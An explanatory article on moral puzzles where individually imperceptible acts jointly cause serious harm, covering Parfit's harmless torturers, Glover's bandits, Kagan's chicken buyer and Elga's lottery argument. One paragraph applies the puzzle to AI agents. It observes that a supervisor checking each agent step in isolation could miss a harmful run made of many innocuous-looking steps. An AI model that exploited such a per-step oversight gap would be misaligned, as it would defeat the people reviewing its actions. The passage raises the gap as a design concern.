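# Moral puzzles where individually harmless acts combine into serious harm

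## What are these puzzles, and why are they hard?

Some acts seem harmless one at a time but cause serious harm together. Moral philosophers have argued about such acts since the 1970s, often under the name "the inefficacy problem", which is the difficulty of saying why an act is wrong when the harm would occur with or without it. Their examples include overfishing, car exhaust and imaginary machines for causing pain. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described the best-known machine, and two ways of running it, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

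In the first version, the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. In the second version, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses one button, which turns the switch once on each of the thousand instruments. The victims end up in the same severe pain as before.

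Both versions involve a million turns of a switch, with each torturer making a thousand and each victim receiving a thousand. In the Bad Old Days, a torturer makes all his turns on one person and puts that person in agony. Under the new arrangement, he makes one turn on each of the thousand victims, and none of them can feel the effect of his turn.

Hardly anyone thinks that the torturers became innocent by reorganising their work. Saying what each of them does wrong is another matter. Three claims about the second version all look true:

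1. The torturers together do something terribly wrong because of the pain they cause, and so at least some of them act wrongly for that reason.
2. An act is wrong for its effects only if it makes someone worse off.
3. No single turn of a switch makes anyone worse off.

The claims cannot all be true. A torturer contributes only one turn on each victim. The third claim implies that this contribution leaves no victim worse off, and the second then implies that its effects do not make it wrong. The same is true of the other 999 torturers, which contradicts the first claim.

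The second half of the first claim matters here because one could say that the group does wrong though no member does. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* mentions philosophers who accept something close to this and regard such cases as merely unfortunate, though most people find that hard to believe about torturers.

### Why each claim is hard to give up

The second claim rests on an ordinary idea about responsibility. An act makes a difference if the outcome would have been better or worse without it, and if an act makes no difference to anybody, it is unclear who could complain about it. Parfit thought this idea worked well enough while people lived in small communities, where anyone who did a lot of harm had to noticeably harm some particular person, who then had grounds for resentment.

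The third claim looks like a plain description of the machine. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considered a similar device with a single victim and a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Suppose 778 people have flipped theirs. The victim is in considerable pain, but he cannot tell this state from the one with 777 switches flipped. Each flip changes the current in the wires, but the current is not why people object to torture. If pain is what counts, and the two states feel the same, the last flip seems to have done nothing that matters.

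But one can repeat this reasoning at every setting. If each setting is no worse than the one below it, then the thousandth should be no worse than zero, which is plainly false. This problem is related to the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about a heap of sand in which no single grain seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, though many grains do. So there is some reason to doubt the third claim even apart from morality. Philosophers disagree about where the heap argument goes wrong, and that disagreement extends to the case of the torturers.

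A torturer could defend himself without mentioning heaps. In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) sets out the defence in two premises, using a machine whose power level equals the number of people, out of 1,000, who raise a hand. The first premise is that raising your hand is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off. The second is that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed not to make a victim worse off. Elga, who rejects this argument, takes "guaranteed" to mean that the victim is no worse off for your raised hand however many of the other 999 people raise theirs. That is a much stronger claim than saying your hand will probably not matter.

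The puzzle is especially awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good or bad their outcomes are. In the simplest version, act consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best outcome, as Chappell (2021) explains in *Parfit's Ethics*. Critics usually attack this view with cases in which someone harms one person for a greater good. Kagan observed that consequentialists can dismiss those cases because the outcome really is better. They can't say that here, because the outcome is dreadful. The acts seem wrong precisely because of that outcome, but consequentialists have no obvious way to condemn any one of them.

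Deontologists hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing one person to save several, are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. They can condemn the torturers for setting out to torture, but this helps less with people who mean no harm. Parfit described commuters who drive to work instead of taking the bus, each of whom might delay a thousand others by two seconds. Most of us would ignore a two-second delay, but together these delays add up to more than half an hour of other people's time. If everyone drives, everyone is late every day. None of the drivers intends this, and a deontologist who thinks that effects on other people matter at all, as nearly every deontologist does, has to explain what, if anything, each driver did wrong.

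### Glover's bandits

The modern discussion began in 1975, when the British philosopher Jonathan Glover published *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation in Glover 2003). Glover examined several related excuses. A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons might say, correctly, that somebody else would take it otherwise. Another excuse is that a donation to famine relief is a drop in the ocean. Glover quickly dismissed this one where the donation saves a life, because saving one person matters just as much when there are millions whom you cannot save.

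Other excuses of this kind are harder to dismiss, because the individual's contribution really is tiny. Glover illustrated these with a story. A hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred unarmed villagers are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits want to do it again but now have moral qualms. One of them suggests that each bandit take a single bean from every bowl, since each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody can notice the loss in pleasure from one. They do this and eat as much as they did the week before. The villagers again go without lunch, but this time no bandit has done any villager a harm that the villager could detect.

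Glover meant the story as a challenge to anyone who treats unnoticeable harms as zero. Parfit later adapted Glover's idea to benefits, imagining a thousand altruists who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he will not notice once he has a fair amount to drink. If that means nobody has a reason to contribute, and people act on the reasons they have, the cart stays empty. The puzzle therefore covers failures to help as well as harms.

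### Four structures

Much of the confusion about these puzzles comes from treating different kinds of cases as the same. A useful way to tell them apart is to hold fixed what everyone else does and ask whether one more act would change the outcome, then vary what the others do and ask again.

**Unfelt increments.** In these cases, one more act seems to make no difference that anyone could notice, whatever the others do. Examples include the torturers, the bandits, and Glover's case of someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage, and so perhaps leaves the whole community without electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Each additional heater lengthens the power cut by too little for anyone to notice.

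In some of these puzzles, a single act may cause the whole effect by reaching a threshold. Kagan imagined a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. The first 24 customers don't affect how many birds the farm raises and kills, but the twenty-fifth triggers an order for 25 more. Elections work the same way. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, a rival loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. In such cases, your act makes all the difference if a particular number of other people have acted, but you rarely know whether they have.

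In cases of **overdetermination**, more acts contribute to the harm than are needed to produce it. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. But if only one of them had fired, that shot would have made the difference between life and death, whereas no single turn by a torturer could cause serious harm by itself.

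**Small risks that add up.** Parfit asked what would happen if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk. Suppose that each component of each reactor has that chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. If a million such risks are taken independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. An act that causes a catastrophe makes an enormous difference, whatever other people do. Parfit noted that the excuse that a risk is too small to matter is weaker than the torturers' excuse, because it is plausible that a benefit nobody could notice is no benefit, but not that a very small chance is no chance.

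Elga's strict form of the no-difference argument fits only the cases with unfelt increments. A chicken buyer's purchase will probably make no difference, but that isn't guaranteed. A gunman's shot is guaranteed to make no difference only if he knows that the other will fire, and he then faces a different question. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that philosophers often conflate two questions. One is why people should avoid acts that would together cause a harm, while that harm is still avoidable. The other is why anyone should refuse to be among the causes of a harm that will happen regardless, which is the question facing the second gunman and Glover's scientist. The torturers' case can raise either question. At the start of the day the victims' agony is still avoidable, but the last torturer to reach his button may know that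 it no longer is. Nefsky thinks that even he has some moral reason not to press it.

In real cases, it can be hard to tell how individual acts combine to cause harm. A factory's smoke may spread so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from its chimney. Each molecule might do an unnoticeable amount of damage, or molecules might do none until one too many makes a person ill. Kagan suspects that many supposed cases of unfelt increments are cases with a trigger, and that many others are mixtures of the two. The distinction matters because an argument that works for a case with a trigger, such as the butcher's customers, may fail for a case of unfelt increments, such as the torturers.

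### Many agents, or one agent many times

The Bad Old Days also differ from the Harmless Torturers in that a single person turns a single victim's switch a thousand times, needing no one else's help. The puzzle still arises. No single turn makes the victim feel worse, so by the second claim no turn is wrong for its effects, yet the torturer does nothing all day except turn the switch. Super (2024), in *Collective Doings in Progress and the Attribution Problem*, accordingly treats the inefficacy problem as one that occurs both within one person's life and across a group.

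Each of the four structures has a version of both kinds.

| Structure | Many agents who each act once | One agent who acts many times |
|---|---|---|
| Unfelt increments | A thousand torturers each turn every victim's switch once | One torturer turns one victim's switch a thousand times |
| Threshold | Twenty-five customers each buy a chicken, and the last purchase triggers an order | An angler takes one fish a day from a pond until the stock cannot recover |
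| Overdetermination | Two gunmen each fire a fatal shot | A poisoner pours two fatal doses into the same glass |
| Small risks that add up | A million drivers each run one red light at a quiet crossing | One driver runs the same red light every night for years |

The number of agents matters more in some rows than in others. The poisoner can't excuse himself by pointing out that the second dose was superfluous, because he poured the first one too. With two gunmen, neither controls what the other does, so the excuse at least needs an answer. The torturer of the Bad Old Days lies somewhere in between. We can judge his thousand turns as a single course of action, which certainly makes somebody worse off, but he makes them one at a time and can say of each that it will not be felt. The same thought can lead someone into trouble even when he is the only victim, as in the puzzle of the self-torturer,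 who accepts money for each unfelt rise in his own pain.

None of the Harmless Torturers is responsible for a course of action of this sort, because each torturer's acts toward any one victim amount to a single turn.

AI agents, programs that choose and take their own actions to carry out a task, raise both versions of the problem. One agent may read files, run commands and send messages over hundreds of small steps, and several agents may divide a job between them. A supervisor who approves or blocks each step by looking only at that step's effects relies on something like the second claim. Whether this is good enough depends on whether a run, the complete record of an agent's steps on one task, can be wrong when every step passes inspection.

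## Can an act harm someone if the victim cannot feel the difference?

Parfit thought that a single turn of the switch can make a victim's pain slightly worse even if the victim cannot notice the change, and that these imperceptible harms matter morally. He therefore rejected the claim that no single turn makes a victim worse off, which the torturers' excuse depends on.

If Parfit is right, each torturer does as much harm as he did before they reorganised their work. Suppose that each of a victim's thousand turns adds a thousandth of his final agony. Each torturer still adds a thousand of these small amounts, so he causes as much pain as when he spent the whole day on one man.

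### Harms too small to notice

Parfit (1981) used an earlier version of the water cart story to argue for counting tiny effects. In this version, each donor could carry a pint to one wounded man instead of using the cart, but much of the water would evaporate on the way. The cart prevents this and is plainly the better way to give, even though each man gets only one drop of any donor's pint. Anyone who ignores benefits too small to perceive has to conclude that every donor who used the cart wasted a pint.

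That conclusion is hard to accept, but this doesn't quite show that a drop helps anybody. The mistake might lie in judging the donors one at a time. Glover's "Principle of Divisibility" had a similar weakness. It held that if it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a detectable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, finds the support for this principle weak, because Glover mostly pointed to the unpleasant results of rejecting it.

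Unfelt harms are easy to believe in when the harm is something other than a feeling. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) cites the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal, after which many people allegedly suffered painless, slightly harmful effects that they could not perceive. A small dose of radiation can damage someone's cells without their feeling it, and it would be odd to call that harmless.

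Kagan was willing to allow harms of that sort. But the torture machine is bad because of the pain it causes, and he doubted that it makes sense for a pain to get worse without feeling worse. The idea that it could is hardest to accept for a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter to how well someone's life goes. Kagan argued that everyone else faces the same difficulty here, since everyone agrees that pain is one of the things that matter.

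One could answer that our feelings are poor measuring instruments. Spiekermann gives the example of cutting a piece of butter in two. The halves feel equally heavy, but a good enough scale would show that one is heavier. Similarly, a sensitive voltmeter could show the victim that something had changed when another torturer pressed his button. Spiekermann has some sympathy with measuring harm like this, but he thinks its defenders must explain what makes an act wrong if nobody experiences any of its consequences. The comparison with butter also partly begs the question, because butter has a weight whether or not anybody picks it up, whereas Kagan doubts that a pain has any intensity beyond how it feels.

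The phrase "imperceptible pain" may cause part of the trouble, because it suggests a pain that nobody feels. The victim at setting 500 feels a great deal of pain. Parfit needs to claim only that the victim judges it imperfectly, so that it could be slightly worse than it was at setting 499 without his being able to tell. Kagan accepts something close to this, but he reaches that view by arguing that the victim must feel a difference somewhere on the dial.

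### Kagan's argument that some turns must be felt

Kagan supposed, for the sake of argument, that the victim can never perceive a difference between one setting and the next, and then tried to derive a contradiction:

1. At setting 0 the victim is in no pain. If someone asks him whether he is in pain, he answers no.
2. Suppose that no setting feels any different from the one below it.
3. The victim must then give the same answer at setting 1 as at setting 0. A different answer would indicate that the two settings felt different.
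4. The same reasoning applies to settings 2, 3 and so on, and so he must still answer no at setting 1,000.
5. But at setting 1,000 he is in excruciating pain, and he answers yes.
6. The supposition in step 2 is therefore false. At least one setting feels different from the one below it.

Using a million smaller turns instead of a thousand doesn't avoid the argument, which works the same way with more steps. It also doesn't matter that pain may grow worse the longer it lasts. Kagan dealt with this by asking what the victim would say at the same moment under a different setting, rather than what he says as the day goes on.

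Parfit's victims start the day in mild pain, so if asked whether they were in pain, they would answer yes from the beginning. We can generalize the argument to cover them by asking the victim at each setting whether he is in the first state or the last. If he can tell those two states apart, his answer has to change somewhere in between.

Kagan didn't expect the victim to go straight from a confident "no" to a confident "yes". At some setting he might first hesitate, or report mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten. Settings 66 and 67 might also seem the same when he compares them directly, even though 66 feels like setting 0 and 67 does not. Kagan was happy to call such a difference perceivable, but said that anyone who dislikes the word can say instead that the victim feels different at the two settings, whether or not he perceives it. This brings him close to Parfit,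 since both now allow that a turn can make a victim feel slightly worse even when a direct comparison would not reveal it.

Kagan thought the argument settled the matter without experiments. Psychologists might explain why people overlook small differences between neighbouring settings, but he held that if many acts together change how someone feels, at least one of them must make a felt difference. Every supposed case of unfelt increments would therefore contain such a triggering act, and any torturer might be the one who performs it.

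### Nefsky's reply

As Barnett explains in *No Free Lunch* (2018), Julia Nefsky distinguished two versions of the argument in her 2011 reply to Kagan, one that relies on what the victim says and one that does not.

The victim's answers must change at some point, as Kagan said, but it doesn't follow that his sensations change at the same point. Nefsky asked why anyone should take pain reports to be perfect indicators of sensations, since the victim has only two answers to describe a whole range of them. Spiekermann imagines a victim who says that a setting feels just like the last one, but that he is now in pain, although he denied being in pain before. This victim has noticed that he feels worse than he did in the morning, and he has to start saying yes somewhere, so he may have felt nothing new at the setting where his answer changed.

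Nefsky also considered the possibility that something else would have triggered the change for the worse if a given increase in voltage had not occurred. Chappell, in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), answered that an earlier increase must then have been responsible. Chappell thinks these cases are always misdescribed, and that either many turns make very small differences or a few make large ones. That seems a fair answer about causes, but it doesn't show that the victim's reports accurately reflect his pain.

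Kagan could drop the reports altogether and argue that the victim is in no pain at setting 0, and that if being in no pain at one setting always meant being in no pain at the next, the victim would be in no pain at setting 1,000. Since this is absurd, one of the turns must take him from no pain to pain. This is the heap argument with pain in place of sand. The same reasoning would prove that plucking a single hair can make someone bald. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but many think that "bald" has no sharp boundary and look for a mistake in the argument. Nefsky objected that Kagan had treated an ancient paradox as if it were a simple proof that there are no vague boundaries.

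Kagan had partly foreseen this. He observed that the heap argument requires only the claim that one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, not the claim that one grain never makes a perceptible difference. His own conclusion was that some turn feels different from the one before, which could be true even if no single turn took the victim from "no pain" to "pain".

That defence also assumes that feeling the same is a transitive relation. Weighing the same is transitive, because if A weighs the same as B and B weighs the same as C, then A weighs the same as C. Feeling the same may not be. Spiekermann compares pain with a series of colour patches that runs gradually from green to orange. An observer might be unable to tell any patch from its neighbour but easily tell the first from the last. If pain works like that, each setting can feel the same as the one before it even though setting 1,000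 feels nothing like setting 0, and there is no contradiction for Kagan to exploit. Most philosophers have taken relations like "looks the same as" to be non-transitive, though a few have argued the opposite, so Kagan would need to defend this assumption.

### What theories of vagueness imply

Nefsky showed that Kagan hadn't proved his conclusion, but not that it is false. Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024) examines what the leading theories of vagueness imply about the machine. The article is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021).

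The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) defines vague terms as those with unclear boundaries of application, such as "bald", "tall" and "heap". "In pain" seems to be another. Gunnemyr looked at three theories of how such terms work, and all three put a sharp boundary somewhere on the dial.

On the **epistemic view**, vagueness is a kind of ignorance. There is an exact setting at which the victim begins to be in pain, but nobody, including the victim, knows which one it is.

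**Three-valued logic** allows a statement to be indefinite as well as true or false. With 120 switches flipped, for instance, it might be indefinite whether the victim is in pain. This approach still has sharp boundaries, because one flip takes the statement "the victim is in pain" from false to indefinite, and a later flip takes it from indefinite to true.

**Supervaluationism** treats a vague word as having many acceptable precise meanings. "Tall", for example, could mean taller than 178 centimetres or taller than 180. A statement counts as true if it is true on every acceptable meaning. So it is true that the victim's pain begins at some setting, because every acceptable meaning of "pain" puts the beginning somewhere. But it is not true that his pain begins at exactly setting 120, because some acceptable meaning puts the beginning elsewhere.

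All three theories therefore imply that some turn takes the victim from not being in pain to being in pain, which is what Nefsky said Kagan had no right to assume. Gunnemyr grants that one could instead say that there are no heaps and no extreme pains, or that the ordinary rules of logic don't apply to vague words. These options seem worse than admitting a boundary. People often find such sharp boundaries incredible, but Andersson and Werkmäster (2026) argue in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond* that they are less surprising if they come at the end of a gradual decline in "resilience". Roughly, the closer someone gets to the boundary of baldness, the fewer hairs they can lose without going bald.

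But people can't necessarily feel a boundary in the meaning of a word. Suppose English speakers became slightly readier to call a sensation a pain, so that the boundary moved from setting 120 to setting 119. The victim at setting 119 would now count as being in pain, but he would feel exactly as he did before. Gunnemyr assumes, as Kagan did, that only perceptible differences in pain matter morally. If so, a torturer who takes the victim across the boundary may have done nothing that matters morally. The theories of vagueness support Kagan's claim that there is a threshold, but they don't show that the victim feels any difference when he crosses it.

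Kagan's remark about settings 66 and 67 suggests a way to close this gap. The victim can't tell setting 1 from setting 0, but he can tell setting 1,000 from setting 0. It seems to follow that there is a first setting that he can tell from 0, and that this setting must feel different from the one below it. Gunnemyr replies that there may be no first such setting. For some settings, it might be indeterminate whether they feel different from setting 0. For others, it might be indeterminate whether it is indeterminate, and so on without end. Nobody has shown that pain behaves like this, but Kagan claimed that cases of unfelt increments are impossible, so the mere possibility is enough to resist his claim.

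### Barnett's staircase

Barnett avoided these questions about perception by considering many victims at once. He argued against the principle that adding or removing one drop of water can never make a thirsty person's suffering better or worse.

Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to the top canteen, which holds 10,000 drops, or a full pint. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she go to the top and everybody else move down a step. Each of the others would lose one drop, which by the principle makes no difference to them, and she would gain almost a pint. The move should therefore reduce the total suffering.

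It is very hard to believe that the move reduces their suffering. There is still one traveller on every step, and Barnett stipulates that they all experience thirst in the same way. The only change is who stands where. If they made the same move 10,000 times, they would all be back on their original steps, yet every move would supposedly have reduced their suffering. The obvious way to avoid this result is to say that at least some of the travellers who lost a drop were worse off for it.

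The same argument works for the torture machine with a thousand victims, one on each setting from 1 to 1,000. The person at 1,000 moves down to 1, and everyone else moves up by one. If a single turn never hurts, 999 people are no worse off and one has escaped from agony. Yet there is still exactly one victim on each setting.

In another of Barnett's arguments, someone shares out 5,000 pints among the 10,000 travellers in the way that relieves the most suffering. We could then take a drop from everyone who has any water and collect at least half a pint for somebody who needs it. If a drop never matters, this improves on a distribution that was supposed to be the best possible. Barnett thought this argument weaker, because someone who regards suffering as imprecise may deny that there is a best distribution. The staircase argument doesn't assume that there is one, but it does assume a Pareto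 principle, that if one person's suffering falls and nobody else's changes, the total falls.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, looked for a way to reject this principle. One could say that a group's suffering can increase even if no member's does. They noted that some other mental states seem to work this way. A committee whose members disagree may become more confused when one of them grows more confident, though no member is more confused than before. Perhaps the 9,999 travellers who moved down a step suffer more as a group, by enough to cancel the gain of the one who went to the top. This would also explain why people should pour their pints into the cart, since a pint could relieve the group without relieving anyone in it.

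The comparison with the committee isn't very convincing. A committee is confused partly because of how its members' beliefs fit together, and the suffering of separate travellers seems to have no counterpart to this. In any case, Carlson and colleagues found a new argument that works even if one gives up Barnett's principle for large groups.

Suppose that Dee and Ed are the only people suffering, and that 100 drops is the smallest amount that can ever make a difference to anybody. Consider three ways of giving them water:

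| | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 500 drops | 600 drops | 501 drops |
| Ed | 500 drops | 401 drops | 501 drops |

Between the first outcome and the second, Dee gains 100 drops and so suffers less. Ed loses only 99, which by assumption makes no difference to him, so there is less suffering in the second outcome than in the first. Between the second and the third, Ed gains 100 drops and Dee loses 99, so there is less suffering again. The third outcome therefore involves less suffering than the first. But the only difference between those two is that Dee and Ed each have one more drop in the third. If fewer than 100 drops can't help either of them, it is close to absurd that one drop each should help them as a pair.

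This argument still uses a Pareto principle, but only for two people, where it is much harder to doubt. The argument also doesn't require 100 drops to be an exact limit. Suppose that amounts below 90 drops certainly make no difference, amounts above 110 certainly do, and amounts in between are unclear. Carlson and colleagues replace the second outcome with 611 drops for Dee and 411 for Ed, and the third with 522 each. Every loss is now 89 drops and every gain is 111, so the same problem arises.

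A defender could instead say that suffering with one more drop is neither greater than, less than, nor equal to suffering without it. Philosophers make similar claims about careers or works of art, which are good in different ways. The claim is less plausible when the only difference is a single drop of water.

Barnett concluded that the travellers will suffer more if I keep my pint. Carlson and colleagues think this goes too far. Even if a drop sometimes makes a difference, it might do so at only a few points between an empty canteen and a full one, and my drop might not fall on any of them. Martin Montminy, whom Elga lists among the critics of this kind of Pareto principle, rejects both Barnett's view and the view that tiny contributions never matter. Montminy holds that in a range of cases it is indeterminate whether they matter.

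### Elga's lottery

Elga wanted a proof that would not depend on pain reports, on the transitivity of "feels the same as" or on any claim about the suffering of groups. It has a single victim and uses a lottery in place of the staircase. The aim is to show that two claims used in the torturers' defence can't both be true:

- **No Threshold.** No power level of the machine is worse for the victim than the level just below it.
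- **Permissible.** If only one person's well-being is at stake, an act that is guaranteed to leave that person no worse off is permissible.

Imagine a fair draw from a thousand numbered tickets. The number determines how strongly the machine shocks the victim, and you choose which of two lotteries he faces.

| Ticket drawn | Low lottery | High lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
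| 500 | Level 499 | Level 500 |
| 1,000 | Level 999 | Level 1,000 |

On every ticket, including those not shown, the high lottery gives the victim exactly one level more than the low lottery. According to No Threshold, one level more is never worse. So your choosing the high lottery doesn't make the victim worse off on any ticket, and by Permissible you may choose it.

Elga then adds a premise called **Harm**: if it is permissible to subject someone to one prospect rather than another, the first is not worse for him than the second. It follows that the high lottery is not worse for the victim than the low one.

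Ticket numbers aside, both lotteries give the victim a 1-in-1,000 chance of each level from 1 to 999. They differ only in the remaining 1-in-1,000 chance. In the low lottery it is a chance of level 0, where he feels no discomfort, and in the high lottery it is a chance of level 1,000, which is horrible. Choosing the high lottery therefore replaces a chance of the best outcome with an equal chance of the worst.

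Two more premises turn this into a contradiction. **Endpoints** is the premise that level 1,000 is much worse than level 0, which is part of the machine's description. **Worsen** is the principle that a lottery becomes worse if you replace one of its outcomes with a much worse one and change nothing else. Together they imply that the high lottery is worse than the low one, but No Threshold, Permissible and Harm imply that it isn't. If we keep Harm, Worsen and Endpoints, we have to give up No Threshold or Permissible, and the no-difference argument needs both.

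Someone who wants to save that argument must therefore reject one of the other three premises. Rejecting Endpoints is not a serious option, since without it there would be no torture to explain. Harm might fail in other settings, because morality may sometimes allow people to do what is worse for someone else, for instance to keep a promise or avoid a great sacrifice. But those exceptions don't apply here, because the victim's well-being is the only consideration.

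Worsen is probably the best place to resist the argument. A defender could insist on comparing the lotteries ticket by ticket, and on that comparison the high lottery never looks worse. But we can rearrange the high lottery without changing any of the chances. Let ticket 1 give level 1,000, ticket 2 give level 1, ticket 3 give level 2, and so on up to ticket 1,000, which gives level 999. The rearranged lottery is plainly worse than the low lottery, because it gives the same result on every ticket except the first, where the victim gets level 1,000 instead of level 0. To deny that the original high lottery is also worse, the defender would have to say that it matters to the victim which numbers go with which levels, which is hard to believe about a fair draw where his chance of each level is the same.

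Elga supports Worsen with an example about prizes. Suppose you have a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars, and someone offers to replace it with a one-in-a-million chance of a year of extreme discomfort. You should refuse whatever your other possible prizes are, as long as they and their chances stay the same. This holds even if some of those prizes are so strange that nobody could rank them against money or discomfort. The proof therefore doesn't require anyone to put a number on how bad each level is.

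If we accept Permissible for raising a hand, because the act is guaranteed to make nobody worse off, it is difficult to say why the same guarantee shouldn't excuse choosing a lottery. A person deciding whether to raise a hand doesn't know how many others will raise theirs, so the result depends partly on something outside that person's control, much as the result of choosing between the lotteries depends on the draw.

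The proof leaves open whether to give up No Threshold or Permissible. Someone still convinced that no single turn makes the victim worse off can give up Permissible and say that a torturer's act is wrong because of what the torturers do together. Someone who thinks an act must make a difference to be wrong because of its effects will more naturally give up No Threshold and accept that at least one level is worse than the one below it.

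Accepting this doesn't commit anyone to a sharp cutoff. On some views of vagueness, including supervaluationism, it can be true that some level is worse than the one before it even though this isn't true of any particular pair, such as levels 400 and 401. Critics of Kagan who object to sharp boundaries therefore can't use that objection against Elga.

Elga's result also leaves open which turns of the dial do the harm. Each of the thousand turns may make the pain a little worse, as Parfit thought, or only a few may, while the rest make no difference. The proof shows that a torturer who accepts Permissible can't claim that his turn is certain to be harmless. It doesn't rule out a weaker excuse, which Elga deliberately set aside, that his turn might matter but the chance is too small to make pressing the button wrong.

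## Is a tiny chance of causing a large harm enough to make an act wrong?

A small chance of doing harm is a poor excuse if the harm would be large. Suppose a revolver has a bullet in only one of its six chambers, and someone points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. Five times out of six nothing happens, but hardly anyone would call the act harmless.

Consequentialists can explain this with expected value. To find an act's expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the bullet would shorten the stranger's life by thirty years, pulling the trigger shortens it by five years in expectation. On this version of consequentialism, an act is wrong if some alternative has a higher expected value, even if the act turns out to hurt nobody.

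This helps with the torture machine only if some turns of the switch really make the victim worse off. It plainly helps with Kagan's butcher, who orders a new crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales.

### The chicken buyer

Kagan assumed that a chicken on a factory farm suffers more than a customer gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so on average the purchase adds one bird to the butcher's orders.

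The size of the crate makes no difference to this result. If a shop orders N chickens after every N sales, each sale has a 1/N chance of triggering an order, so the expected number of chickens ordered per sale is 1/N × N = 1. The customer can therefore treat the purchase as if it would cause a farm to raise and kill one more chicken, without knowing N.

The same reasoning works for other harms with a trigger. Suppose n people act, one of their acts triggers a harm of size B, and the acts also bring benefits of size g, which the n people share equally. If each act is equally likely to be the trigger, each has an expected value of g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever B is greater than g. So if the group does more harm than good, each member also does more harm than good in expectation, which is the result consequentialists wanted.

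Kagan added the correction that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken today, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away, but if 67 people buy one, none of them could have changed anything, because the butcher would also order two crates for 66 sales. The fiftieth customer's purchase prompts the second order, but if that customer had stayed away, the next one would have prompted it instead. For a customer who has no idea what the total will be, the chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25, and the expected effect is still one bird.

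The argument depends on the customer's ignorance, as Kagan admitted. He imagined a customer who learns from a reliable phone call that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The customer knows that a sixty-seventh purchase will change nothing, and Kagan accepted that consequentialists have no objection to that purchase unless it encourages other people to eat chicken. He thought such calls don't happen in practice, but his critics reply that ordinary shoppers already know something similar.

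### Budolfson's buffers

*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) describes Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has about a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts. But a customer who knows the sales record can be almost certain that this month's sales won't exceed 18,000. If the chance of triggering the larger print run is, say, one in ten million, the expected effect of buying a shirt is 0.0005 of an extra shirt printed.

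Budolfson thinks food supply chains work in much the same way. When meat passes its date at a wholesaler or supermarket, it may go to a dog food plant, so there is some slack at each stage between the customer and the farm. These buffers don't have to be large, as long as they are reliable. Budolfson compares them to a candidate's lead in an election. If voters know the lead is solid, the chance that one vote will decide the result is close to zero.

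Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, put numbers on a shop of this kind. It sells about 9,750 chickens a month and orders 10,000. It will cut its order to 9,500 only if monthly sales fall below 9,500. The expected effect of not buying a chicken there depends heavily on what the customer knows about sales:

| What the customer knows about monthly sales | Chance of cutting the order | Size of the cut | Expected effect |
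|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 500 | 500 birds | 1 bird |
| Between 9,600 and 9,900, except for a 1 per cent chance of a shock that makes every level equally likely | 1 in 50,000 | 500 birds | 0.01 birds |
| Always between 9,600 and 9,900 | 0 | 500 birds | 0 birds |

If customers bought 500 fewer chickens, the shop would order 500 fewer, an average of one fewer for each chicken not bought. The average is therefore a bad guide to what one customer should expect to achieve.

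A purchase might be wrong even if its expected harm is only a hundredth of a chicken's suffering. Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, points out that it would be wrong if one chicken's suffering outweighed the pleasure people get from eating a hundred chickens, which he finds plausible. But this reply no longer works if the chance of causing harm is as small as it is for Richard's customers.

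### Do smaller chances come with larger effects?

Hedden's main reply is that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. Suppose a shop cuts its order after losing 5,000 sales instead of 500. A customer is then a tenth as likely to trigger the cut, but the cut is ten times as large, so the expected effect is still one bird.

Budolfson denies that the effect has to grow in proportion. He argues that even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds. Many raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and when conditions get worse they may simply feed the animals less. Hedden answers that this is true only in the short run. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less to spend next year, and a few may switch to sheep or leave the business. One purchase is very unlikely to have such an effect, but the small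 chance that it will still counts.

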